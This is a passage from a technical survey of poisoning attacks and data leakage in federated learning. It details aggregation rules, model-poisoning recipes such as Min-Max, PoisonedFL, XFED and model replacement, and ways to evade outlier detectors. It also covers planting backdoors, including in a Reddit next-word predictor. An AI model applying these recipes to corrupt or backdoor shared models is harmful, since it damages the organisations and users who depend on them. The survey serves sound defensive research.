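# Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning and the Leakage of Individual Users' Data

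## What is federated learning, and who can attack it from inside?

Federated learning is a way for many parties to train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called clients, may be people's phones or institutions such as hospitals. A central server sends them the current model. Each client trains it a little further on local data and returns only the resulting change, and the server combines these changes into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Their motivating example was the smartphone, where everything the owner types is excellent training data but may include passwords and other text the owner has good reason not to upload.

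*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it to train speech recognition for Siri. Other groups have built systems that let hospitals train models on medical records, or banks train fraud detectors, without pooling their data.

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the data behind an update, so a dishonest client can send a harmful update. This is called poisoning. Every update is also computed from private data and can reveal traces of that data to anyone who reads it, which is called leakage. Much of this leakage requires no poisoning, because even updates that honest clients compute correctly can reveal a good deal.

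### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate in which the loss grows, so a small step against the gradient improves the model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

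1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually for several gradient steps. Its update is the new parameters minus the old ones.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, dropping stragglers once enough clients have reported.
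5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

Daly and colleagues report that one Gboard run trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 such rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each.

The standard rule for the last two steps is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Let *w*ₜ be the shared parameters in round *t*, *u*ₖ the update from client *k*, *n*ₖ the number of training examples that client holds, and *n* the total over all clients in the round. Then

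*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *u*ₖ

Each client counts in proportion to its data. (The original paper averages the clients' new models instead of their updates. Since the weights add up to one, the result is the same.)

Take ten clients with 100 examples each and a model with a single parameter, now at 2.00. Nine honest clients send 0.08, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.10, 0.07, 0.13 and 0.10, which add up to 0.90. The outcome then depends on the tenth:

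| Tenth client sends | Average update | New parameter |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 (honest) | +0.10 | 2.10 |
| −0.10 | +0.08 | 2.08 |
| −0.90 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| −5.90 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

A client with a tenth of the weight moves the average by a tenth of whatever it adds to its update. To force an average of *a* when the others' updates sum to *s*, it sends 10*a* − *s*, which here is 10 × (−0.50) − 0.90 = −5.90. Plain FedAvg doesn't limit the size of an update, so a single client that can guess roughly what the others will send can set the parameter to any value it chooses. Among 6,500 phones with equal data, a client would have to change its update by 650 times as much to cause the same shift. An update that large is easy to notice, and robust aggregation rules such as the median build on this idea by limiting the influence of outliers.

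An attacker can also exploit the weights. Suppose the server uses whatever *n*ₖ each client reports, and the tenth client claims 900 examples instead of 100. It now has half the total weight, so an unremarkable update of −0.10 cancels the other nine clients' updates.

### Phones, institutions and uneven data

One client's influence therefore depends on how many clients there are. Cross-device systems train on potentially billions of phones or similar devices. Cross-silo systems connect a small number of organisations. Avent and colleagues put the typical number at 2 to 100, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Each organisation usually holds far more data than a phone does.

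An attacker with one phone gets few chances to attack. In the Japanese-language run, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point ever contributed. The figures imply that a contributing phone took part a little over twice on average. A hospital in a cross-silo system normally takes part in every round, so it can watch how the model responds and adjust its attack. Avent and colleagues conclude that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in a system of phones but enormously powerful in a cross-silo one.

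The clients' data also differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's dataset looks like a random draw from a common pool. The loss on one client's data then equals, on average, the loss on all clients' data. Federated data are mostly non-IID. People write the same letters with different slants, some emoji are popular only with certain groups, and pictures of kangaroos come mainly from Australia. Some clients also have much more data than others.

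This unevenness helps attackers of both kinds. In the example above, −5.90 stood out because the honest updates lay between 0.07 and 0.13. If they had ranged from −4 to 5, it would hardly have looked strange. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about defences that search for outliers, and adds that inference attacks can also exploit statistical differences between clients. If all clients held the same mixture of data, an attacker could learn little that was specific to any one of them.

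Most researchers don have a network of real phones to test on, so they divide a public dataset among simulated clients, and how they divide it affects the result. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) describes a common extreme in which each client receives only two of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten numerals. It also warns that MNIST can make a method look more general than it is. FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, groups them by writer, which is closer to how data is divided among phones.

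### Who the attackers are and what they see

An inside attacker is either a client or the server, and it can be honest-but-curious or active. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives, while an active attacker also interferes.

| | Honest-but-curious | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Stores the shared models it receives and compares them | Also corrupts its own data or its update |
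| Server | Stores and analyses the updates it receives | Also tampers with training, for example by altering the model it sends out |

A client never receives another client's update. It sees the shared model in the rounds it joins, and if it joins two in a row, the difference between the two models is the combined update of everyone who took part. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that when a client subtracts its own update, the remainder is exactly the other participant's update if there are two participants, and a mixture of the others' updates if there are more. A phone that takes part in one round and then again weeks later learns even less, because the difference between its two models combines the updates from every round in between.

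The server is in a much better position because, without further protection, it receives every update separately in every round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes an honest-but-curious attacker at the server as someone who cannot deploy new code on the server but can keep and process all the data that arrive. An active server can do more, for instance keep a separate copy of the model for one victim. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018), a paper for INFOCOM 2019, presents such an attack.

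One person may also run many clients, either by compromising real devices or by registering false ones (a Sybil attack). In the ten-client example, the lone attacker sent −5.90 to bring the average to −0.50. Five colluding clients could produce the same average by sending −1.10 each, if the five honest clients each sent 0.10.

### Two axes of poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the local training data, perhaps by changing labels, and then trains as prescribed. In a model poisoning attack, the attacker alters the update itself, as the tenth client did. Model poisoning is more powerful because the attacker can directly send any update that corrupted data would produce, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands corrupted data. But data poisoning requires less access, since someone who can influence what a device records can do it without controlling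 the device's software.

Poisoning attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the shared model's overall accuracy. A client might assign random labels to its examples (data poisoning) or send a large random update (model poisoning). Targeted poisoning causes a chosen error and leaves other behaviour normal. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. The attacker can relabel green cars in its own data or write an update that causes the same error. This attack is called a backdoor because a particular type of input triggers the error. The trigger can also be artificial, such as a small mark that the attacker adds to a picture.

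Targeted and untargeted aims are not always distinct. An attack on a feature that occurs in every test image has an untargeted effect, whatever the attacker intended.

### Grades of leakage

Leakage also varies, first in what the attacker learns. The weakest form reveals only what a class looks like in general. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) describes a malicious client that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate other clients' data. A GAN trains one network to produce imitations and another to tell them from real examples. Melis and colleagues doubt that this attack amounts to a breach. A generated 9 resembles any handwritten 9, and when the model classifies faces by gender, the attack produces a generic female face that does not reveal whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training set. Any useful classifier has to contain this kind of information. They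 count an attack as a privacy violation only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same class.

Membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training data. In one experiment, a client inferred whether a specific location profile had been used to train a gender classifier. It identified every profile that had been used, and 99% of its positive answers were correct. If a dataset consists only of patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

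Property inference finds a general feature of a dataset. Melis and colleagues could tell whether people in the training photographs wore glasses, although the model was trained for an unrelated task, recognising gender or race.

The strongest attacks recover an actual record. Wang and colleagues report that Aono and colleagues did this earlier for a batch of one example. In the model's first layer, the gradient for the weights is the gradient for the bias (a constant that the layer adds) multiplied by the input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input.

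Leakage is user-level when any of these findings points to a particular client. McMahan and colleagues' original paper gives a simple example. If a language model takes word counts as input and a phone sends the gradient over all its data, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the owner has typed. If the server can link the update to the phone, it can link the words to the owner. Averaging does not require that link, and the same paper suggests that phones could send updates through an anonymising network. A client sees combined updates, so it may discover that somebody's training data contain a certain record without being able to tell whose. Poisoning can make the record easier to detect, but it doesn't remove this limit, because the poisoner still sees a combined update.

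"User" here means the client, which on a phone is usually also a person. When the clients are institutions, several of them may hold data on the same person. A patient may visit several hospitals, and, as *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) observes, one person may hold credit cards at different banks. Tracing a record to a hospital does not identify the patient, and a patient's data may be exposed through more than one hospital. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could tell that a person's data had been used anywhere in the federation. They spread individual writers' characters from FEMNIST over several simulated institutions. The risk was clearly higher for the jointly trained model than for models that each institution trained alone, and as high as when the data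 was pooled.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. This hides which client contributed what, though the sum may still reveal some information.

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one unit of data can affect the output of a randomised procedure *A*. The unit is a single record in record-level DP and a client's whole dataset in user-level DP. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit, and any set *S* of possible outputs, *A* must satisfy P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection.

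Neither user-level nor record-level DP fits a patient with files at three hospitals. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) describes user-level DP as practical for phones but ill-suited to organisations that hold many people's data. Record-level DP protects only one file at a time. Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) calculated in *ULDP-FL* that a guarantee of ε = 2.85 for one record weakens to about ε = 2,100 for a group of 32 records, which is no protection in practice. They instead propose limiting each person's total influence across all the institutions.

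In Google's new Gboard system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Servers process the data in trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that keep their contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program they run. A phone can still supply false data, but it no longer computes an update that it could alter, and the operator has no individual updates to read. Hardware bugs and side channels, such as patterns of memory access, could still expose private data to the operator.

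## How does untargeted poisoning degrade the shared model?

An untargeted attacker may aim to make the shared model so inaccurate that its owner abandons it. The crudest methods require no knowledge of the other clients. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) lists three: send random numbers, add random noise to an honest update, or reverse the sign of an honest update. ("Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction.)

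These attacks do little harm to an average when the malicious updates are of normal size. In the earlier ten-client example, a client that flipped the sign of its update lowered the average only slightly. Random noise does even less harm over time, because it pushes a parameter up in one round and down in the next.

Malicious updates do damage through their size. The client that sent −5.90 reversed the average on its own, and an attacker can do the same to every parameter at once. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), fake clients sent random updates to a server that used a plain average, and the error of an MNIST digit classifier rose from 2% to 90%, the same as guessing among ten digits. When the server used a trimmed mean instead, the error was 3%.

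### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose the tenth client sends −5.90 and the nine honest ones send the same updates as before. Sorted from lowest to highest, the updates the server receives are −5.90, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13.

The median is the middle value, or the mean of the middle two when the number of values is even. Here the middle two are both 0.10, so the median is 0.10. Sending −5,900 instead of −5.90 would not change it.

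The trimmed mean drops the *β* largest and *β* smallest values and averages the rest. With *β* = 1, it drops −5.90 and 0.13, and the other eight values average 0.096.

Krum adopts a single client's update, the one with the closest neighbours. If *c* of the *n* clients may be malicious, the server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the *n* − *c* − 2 nearest others. With *n* = 10 and *c* = 1, each update has seven neighbours. An update of 0.10 scores 0.0019, 0.13 scores 0.0073, and −5.90 scores about 251. Krum returns 0.10 because it has the lowest score.

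The median and trimmed mean treat each of an update's many parameters separately, while Krum measures distances between whole updates. Krum can therefore select an update with one badly wrong parameter if its other parameters are close enough to those in other updates. Bulyan, a later rule, prevents this by running Krum repeatedly to pick candidates and then taking a trimmed mean of them, but it tolerates malicious clients only up to about a quarter of the total. Multi-Krum averages several selected updates instead of adopting a single one as Krum does.

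These rules work well when honest clients roughly agree. In the two cases compared here, three of the ten clients are malicious and the seven honest updates average 0.10. Each attacker sends −0.70 against the median and trimmed mean (*β* = 3), and −0.30 against Krum (*c* = 3).

| | Honest updates close together | Honest updates far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Honest values | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | −0.60, −0.40, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 |
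| Median | 0.085 | −0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.085 | −0.25 |
| Krum | 0.10 | −0.30 |

In the right-hand column, all three rules move the parameter the wrong way. The trimmed mean discards every malicious value, but it also discards the three highest honest values, which had made the average positive. Krum picks a malicious update because the three attackers sent identical values, which makes their updates one another's nearest neighbours. Non-IID data spread honest updates apart as they are in this column.

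### When the attacker knows the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out what an attacker should send if it knows the server's rule. Let *w* be the model that the server would compute in this round without an attack, and *w*′ the model it computes with one. Let *s* be a list of signs, with *s*ⱼ = +1 if parameter *j* would have risen and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses its submissions to maximise

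*s*ᵀ(*w* − *w*′) = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ − *w*′ⱼ)

so it pushes each parameter as far as it can against the direction of honest training.

For the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker's best choice is the one in the table above. If a parameter would have risen without the attack, all malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one. If it would have fallen, they send values just above the highest. For Krum, one malicious client submits the model it has just received minus *λs*, and the others submit near-copies of that submission so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large *λ* and halves it until a trial run of Krum selects the malicious model.

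All this assumes that the attacker can see every honest client's model. In a weaker version it sees only what its own clients would honestly have sent. It computes the mean and standard deviation of those and submits values three to four standard deviations from the mean, where it expects to be beyond nearly all honest clients. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and moderately non-IID data, a neural network trained on MNIST made these errors:

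| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Attacker sees own clients only | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Krum did worst, probably because it uses a single client's model as the new shared model. In further tests, the attacks began to work once malicious clients made up 10% to 15% of the total. The training error kept falling during the attack, so watching for a sudden jump would not have exposed them. Attackers did benefit from knowing the aggregation rule. In tests with a simpler classifier, an attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%, and one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%.

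### Staying inside the honest spread

Other attackers start from the average honest update *ū* and push it in a harmful direction *p*:

malicious update = *ū* + *γp*

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts two attacks from 2019 in this common form. The attacks differ in *p* and in how the attacker chooses *γ*, the size of the push.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shifts each malicious update from the mean of the honest values along their standard deviation. For each parameter *j*, with mean *μ*ⱼ and standard deviation *σ*ⱼ, every malicious client sends *μ*ⱼ + *zσ*ⱼ. The attacker wants this value to become the median. With *c* malicious clients among *n*, that requires *s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *c* honest clients whose values happen to lie further out. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function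 Φ, the attacker can use the largest *z* for which Φ(*z*) < (*n* − *s*)/*n*. With 24 malicious clients among 50, *s* is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and *z* is 1.75.

The attacker can estimate *μ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ from its own clients, so it doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or see anyone else's data. In the main test on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), about 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced it by 66% of that figure under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes a small shift with the honest majority's updates, whereas Krum may adopt a shifted update in full.

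The experiment used a larger *z* than the formula allows, though. With ten malicious clients among 51, the limit is only about 0.5, half of what the attackers used. Later results vary widely. When Xie, Fang and Gong gave the attacker access to every honest update, the CIFAR-10 error under the trimmed mean still rose only from 34.7% to 35.2%.

Inner-product manipulation exploits a gap in the theory behind robust rules. The proofs limit how far the combined gradient can be from the true one. But as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires*, training makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product is not negative:

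⟨true gradient, combined gradient⟩ ≥ 0

Near the end of training, the true gradient approaches zero, so even a small permitted error can reverse the direction of the update. The attacker sends −*εū*, the honest average reversed and rescaled. This is the common form with *p* = −*ū* and *γ* = 1 + *ε*.

Against the median, a large *ε* works best because it puts all malicious values on one side of the honest ones. With 12 malicious clients among 25, the median is the honest value closest to the malicious ones. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove that this median has the wrong sign on average once the true gradient is smaller than *σ*/√12, about 0.29 standard deviations. Against Krum, *ε* has to be small to keep the malicious updates near the honest ones. Training curves from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's CIFAR-10 experiments show 12 of 25 clients defeating the median and 11 of 25 defeating Krum. The attackers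 controlled nearly half the clients and could see every honest gradient, so the results refute the guarantees more than they demonstrate a practical threat.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the fixed push with a search. Their Min-Max attacker takes a harmful direction, for instance *p* = −*ū*/‖*ū*‖, and finds the largest *γ* for which the malicious update *m* satisfies

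maxᵢ ‖*m* − *u*ᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ‖

where *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are honest updates. The malicious update is then no further from any honest one than the two most distant honest ones are from each other. Min-Sum limits the total squared distance instead:

Σᵢ ‖*m* − *u*ᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ‖²

For the widely spread updates in the table above, the largest distance between two honest updates is 1.50, so Min-Max can push a malicious update down to −0.60. Min-Sum can push it to −0.70. For the closely grouped updates, neither attack can go below 0.07.

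The attacker doesn't need to know the server's aggregation rule, and it can use its own clients' honest updates if it cannot see the others'. Under that restriction, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attack cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 44.5 percentage points, compared with 30.0 for A Little Is Enough and 11.8 for Fang and colleagues' attack. Both attacks are still standard tests, used for example in the benchmark *SoK* (2025) and to evaluate the defence *FedGraM* (2025).

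Some of these attacks' reputation may come from how researchers test them. *FedReview* (2024) notes that with *p* = −*ū*/‖*ū*‖, Min-Max only rescales the honest average, usually reversing its sign, and that earlier tests used single gradients or very short local training. With longer local training, it found that Min-Max failed even against an undefended server, because the malicious updates could not cancel the honest ones. By contrast, Xie, Fang and Gong found that Min-Max raised the error of plain averaging on MNIST from 2% to 98%. They gave the attacker all honest updates, and each client made one training pass over its data per round.

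### Pushing the same way in every round

The attacks so far treat each round as a separate problem. Xie, Fang and Gong noticed that this wastes much of the attacker's effort. They tested Fang and colleagues' attack in a training run on MNIST with the trimmed mean. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed its push on about 10% of parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. In the last 1,500 or so, it reversed its push on more than 40%, the pushes largely cancelled out, and the model recovered.

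An attacker who can move a parameter by only 0.01 per round can still move it by 10 over 1,000 rounds by always pushing in the same direction. Choosing the direction at random each round would typically move it by about 0.3. A defence that limits the damage in each round may therefore do little to limit the total.

Their attack, PoisonedFL, uses this difference. At the start, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter and keeps this list *s* throughout. In round *t* each fake client sends

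*c*ₜ · ‖*w*ₜ₋₁ − *w*ₜ₋₂‖ · *v*ₜ ⊙ *s*

where ⊙ multiplies parameter by parameter. The middle factor is the length of the shared model's last step, so the malicious update grows and shrinks with normal training. The vector *v*ₜ sets the relative size of the push on each parameter. To find it, the attacker subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last update from the shared model's last step and treats what is left as an estimate of the honest clients' contribution.

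The factor *c*ₜ starts at 8. The attacker checks how many parameters have moved in the direction of *s* over the past 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, the server has probably been filtering out the malicious updates, so the attacker reduces *c*ₜ by 30%, though never below 0.5.

All the attacker needs is the shared model, which the server sends to its clients anyway. It doesn't know the rule or any honest update, and instead of compromising real phones it can register emulated ones. In the main experiments there were 240 fake clients alongside 1,200 genuine ones, and the server picked a tenth of all clients in each round. The errors on MNIST show how far the attack outdid the earlier ones, even though the researchers let those see every honest update:

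| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 12.6% | 88.7% |

In the FLTrust defence, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that resemble the result. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, the PoisonedFL attack reduced the model to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. It was weaker on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. There, the filtering defence FLAME held the error to 28%, and Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than PoisonedFL against the trimmed mean.

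### Attackers that never communicate

Most of these attacks require the malicious clients to share what they know or send matching updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that this is hard to arrange. An attack that needs 20% of a million phones would have to coordinate 200,000 of them through a control server that firewalls might detect, and fake clients would have to pass identity checks. *XFED* proposes malware that works on each phone without coordinating with the others.

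In XFED, each infected client first trains honestly to obtain its own model *φ*, then sends

*φ* − *μ* · *φ*/‖*φ*‖

The malicious client now only has to choose *μ*, the size of the push. It cannot see how much honest clients differ, so it estimates this from the steps the shared model has taken so far. For each parameter, it computes the median step and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds barely affect. It adds four times the deviation to the median and uses the length of the resulting vector as *μ*. The malicious clients do not communicate, but in most of the tests their pushes still pointed in similar directions because the data was IID, which makes honest models resemble one another.

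With 20% of clients malicious, the CIFAR-10 model lost the following amounts of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | PoisonedFL | Min-Max | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 38.2 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 50.9 | 16.0 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 |
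| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 | 62.2 | not tested |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 8.7 | not tested |

Mouri and colleagues write that XFED beats existing attacks in almost all cases. That overstates the CIFAR-10 results, where at least one older attack did more damage under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. More importantly, attackers who did not coordinate did nearly as much damage as those who did, and sometimes more. On MNIST, 5% of clients were enough to get past several defences, including FLAME.

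These numbers also conflict with the earlier ones. PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by only 8.9 points under FLAME here, whereas in Xie, Fang and Gong's test it raised the CIFAR-10 error under the same defence from 38% to 80%. Mouri and colleagues trained for 255 rounds with 50 clients, which leaves little time for an attack that builds up over many rounds. A ranking of attacks from one set-up may not hold in another.

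FLTrust was the only defence that held up consistently in the XFED tests, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the server can collect a clean dataset. That dataset has to be representative, since making its mix of classes much more lopsided cut the model's accuracy on Purchase from 74% to 62%. PoisonedFL had also defeated FLTrust in the longer runs.

### Detecting malicious updates

A server can also try to identify malicious updates and discard or down-weight them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, it cut the worst loss of accuracy from 36.8 points to 6.1, even counting an attack designed against it.

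FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. PoisonedFL's updates are consistent by design, and the attack produced a 90% error rate on MNIST under FLDetector. Xie, Fang and Gong then tested a detector that flags clients whose update signs stay suspiciously constant. The attacker evaded it by flipping a small random share of the signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

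Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, present CRAFT, a recent detector in which the server compresses and decompresses every update it receives and records what changes, including the error, the shift in direction and the compressed size. The server then takes a weighted median, giving more weight to updates whose record is typical of the majority. They tested CRAFT on three datasets against six standard model-poisoning attacks, with 9 of 25 clients malicious. It had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the rest. All the data were IID, however, so the honest updates should have been fairly similar, and the tests don't show how well CRAFT works when honest clients differ widely.

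Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) address non-IID data in *GShield*. Their server learns what honest updates look like during an opening phase, when it assumes no attacker is present, and later rejects updates that don't fit. But they tested the defense against targeted label flipping, in which clients relabel one class as another, so the results don't show whether it would stop attacks such as PoisonedFL or XFED.

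## How does targeted poisoning plant a chosen error?

Label flipping, the attack in the GShield tests, is the simplest way to plant a chosen error. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, say dogs and cats, relabels every dog in its own data as a cat, and trains as instructed. The attacker doesn't need to know the model or the server's rule.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. The data were IID and the server took a plain average. Without an attack, the model correctly identified about 69% of dogs. Malicious clients lowered that figure by the following amounts:

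| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in dogs identified (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

At 40% the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Small attacks do little because averaging dilutes them. Each update makes up a fifth of the round's average, and honest clients still label their dogs correctly. When 10% of clients are malicious, 58% of random draws of five clients include no attacker, and the model can recover in those rounds. In runs where the attackers stopped after round 75, the final model did about as well as one that nobody had attacked. When attackers stayed until the end, the final model identified 57.5% of dogs if the last round included an attacker and 73.1% if it did not.

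### Why overall accuracy can miss a backdoor

Researchers evaluate a targeted attack with two measures, and the attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of the chosen inputs on which the model makes the chosen error. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right.

If the chosen inputs make up a fraction *q* of the test set and the model behaves normally on everything else, even a perfectly successful attack lowers main-task accuracy by at most *q*. Dogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so an attack on them can lower accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Only about 30 of the 60,000 images show green cars, so classifying every green car as a bird lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points, which would be too little to distinguish from the normal variation between rounds. If the trigger is a mark the attacker adds to images, *q* is zero,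 because no ordinary test image carries the mark. To measure the attack's success rate directly, the server's operator would have to know which inputs to test.

### Model replacement

A lone client that trains on mislabelled green cars faces the same dilution as a label flipper. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how to cancel this dilution. The attacker first trains a complete model *x* that does the main task well and contains the backdoor, then calculates the update that would turn the shared model into *x*.

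Under FedAvg, the next model is *w*ₜ plus the weighted average of the updates. Setting this equal to *x*, with *a* for the attacker, gives

*x* = *w*ₜ + (*n*ₐ / *n*) *u*ₐ + Σₖ≠ₐ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *u*ₖ

and solving for the attacker's update gives

*u*ₐ = (*n* / *n*ₐ)(*x* − *w*ₜ) − Σₖ≠ₐ (*n*ₖ / *n*ₐ) *u*ₖ

The attacker can't see the honest updates in the last term. But once the model has nearly converged, they largely cancel out, which leaves

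*u*ₐ ≈ (*n* / *n*ₐ)(*x* − *w*ₜ)

The attacker therefore multiplies its change by *n*/*n*ₐ, which equals the number of clients in the round if all hold equal amounts of data. If the server also multiplies the average by a learning rate *η*, the factor becomes *n*/(*ηn*ₐ).

Take the ten equal clients again, with the parameter at 2.00. The attacker's backdoored model needs it to be 2.03:

| Attacker sends | Late in training (honest updates add up to 0.01) | Early in training (honest updates add up to 0.90) |
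|---|---|---|
| 0.03, unscaled | 2.004 | 2.093 |
| 0.30, scaled by 10 | 2.031 | 2.120 |

The scaled update moves the parameter almost exactly to the target late in training, but early on the honest clients' updates also move it, and it ends up well past the target.

In the image experiment, 100 clients held non-IID shares of CIFAR-10, and ten took part in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three kinds of car for the model to label as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training pictures of these cars. It mixed 20 of them into each batch of 64, so that its model would learn the wrong label but still classify other images correctly, and scaled its update by 100. The factor was 100 rather than ten because the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average in each round.

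One attacker acting in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Data poisoning alone failed under the same conditions. When attackers could return in later rounds, 1% of clients using model replacement did as well as 20% using data poisoning. But the test pictures were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs per backdoor, so the result is weak evidence about green cars in general.

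The other experiment trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete chosen phrases with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker placed the phrase at the end of varied passages and trained only on the last word, so the rest of the model changed little. About eight malicious clients, 0.01% of the total, were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, to reach the same rate, although the paper's introduction puts the number at 400. One attacker could also plant ten such phrases at once, with at least 90% success on each, while main-task accuracy fell by less than one point.

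### Fitting under a limit on update size

An update a hundred times its natural size is easy to spot, at least for a server that can see individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' answer, constrain-and-scale, makes evasion part of the attacker's training. The attacker minimises

*α* · (classification loss) + (1 − *α*) · (anomaly score)

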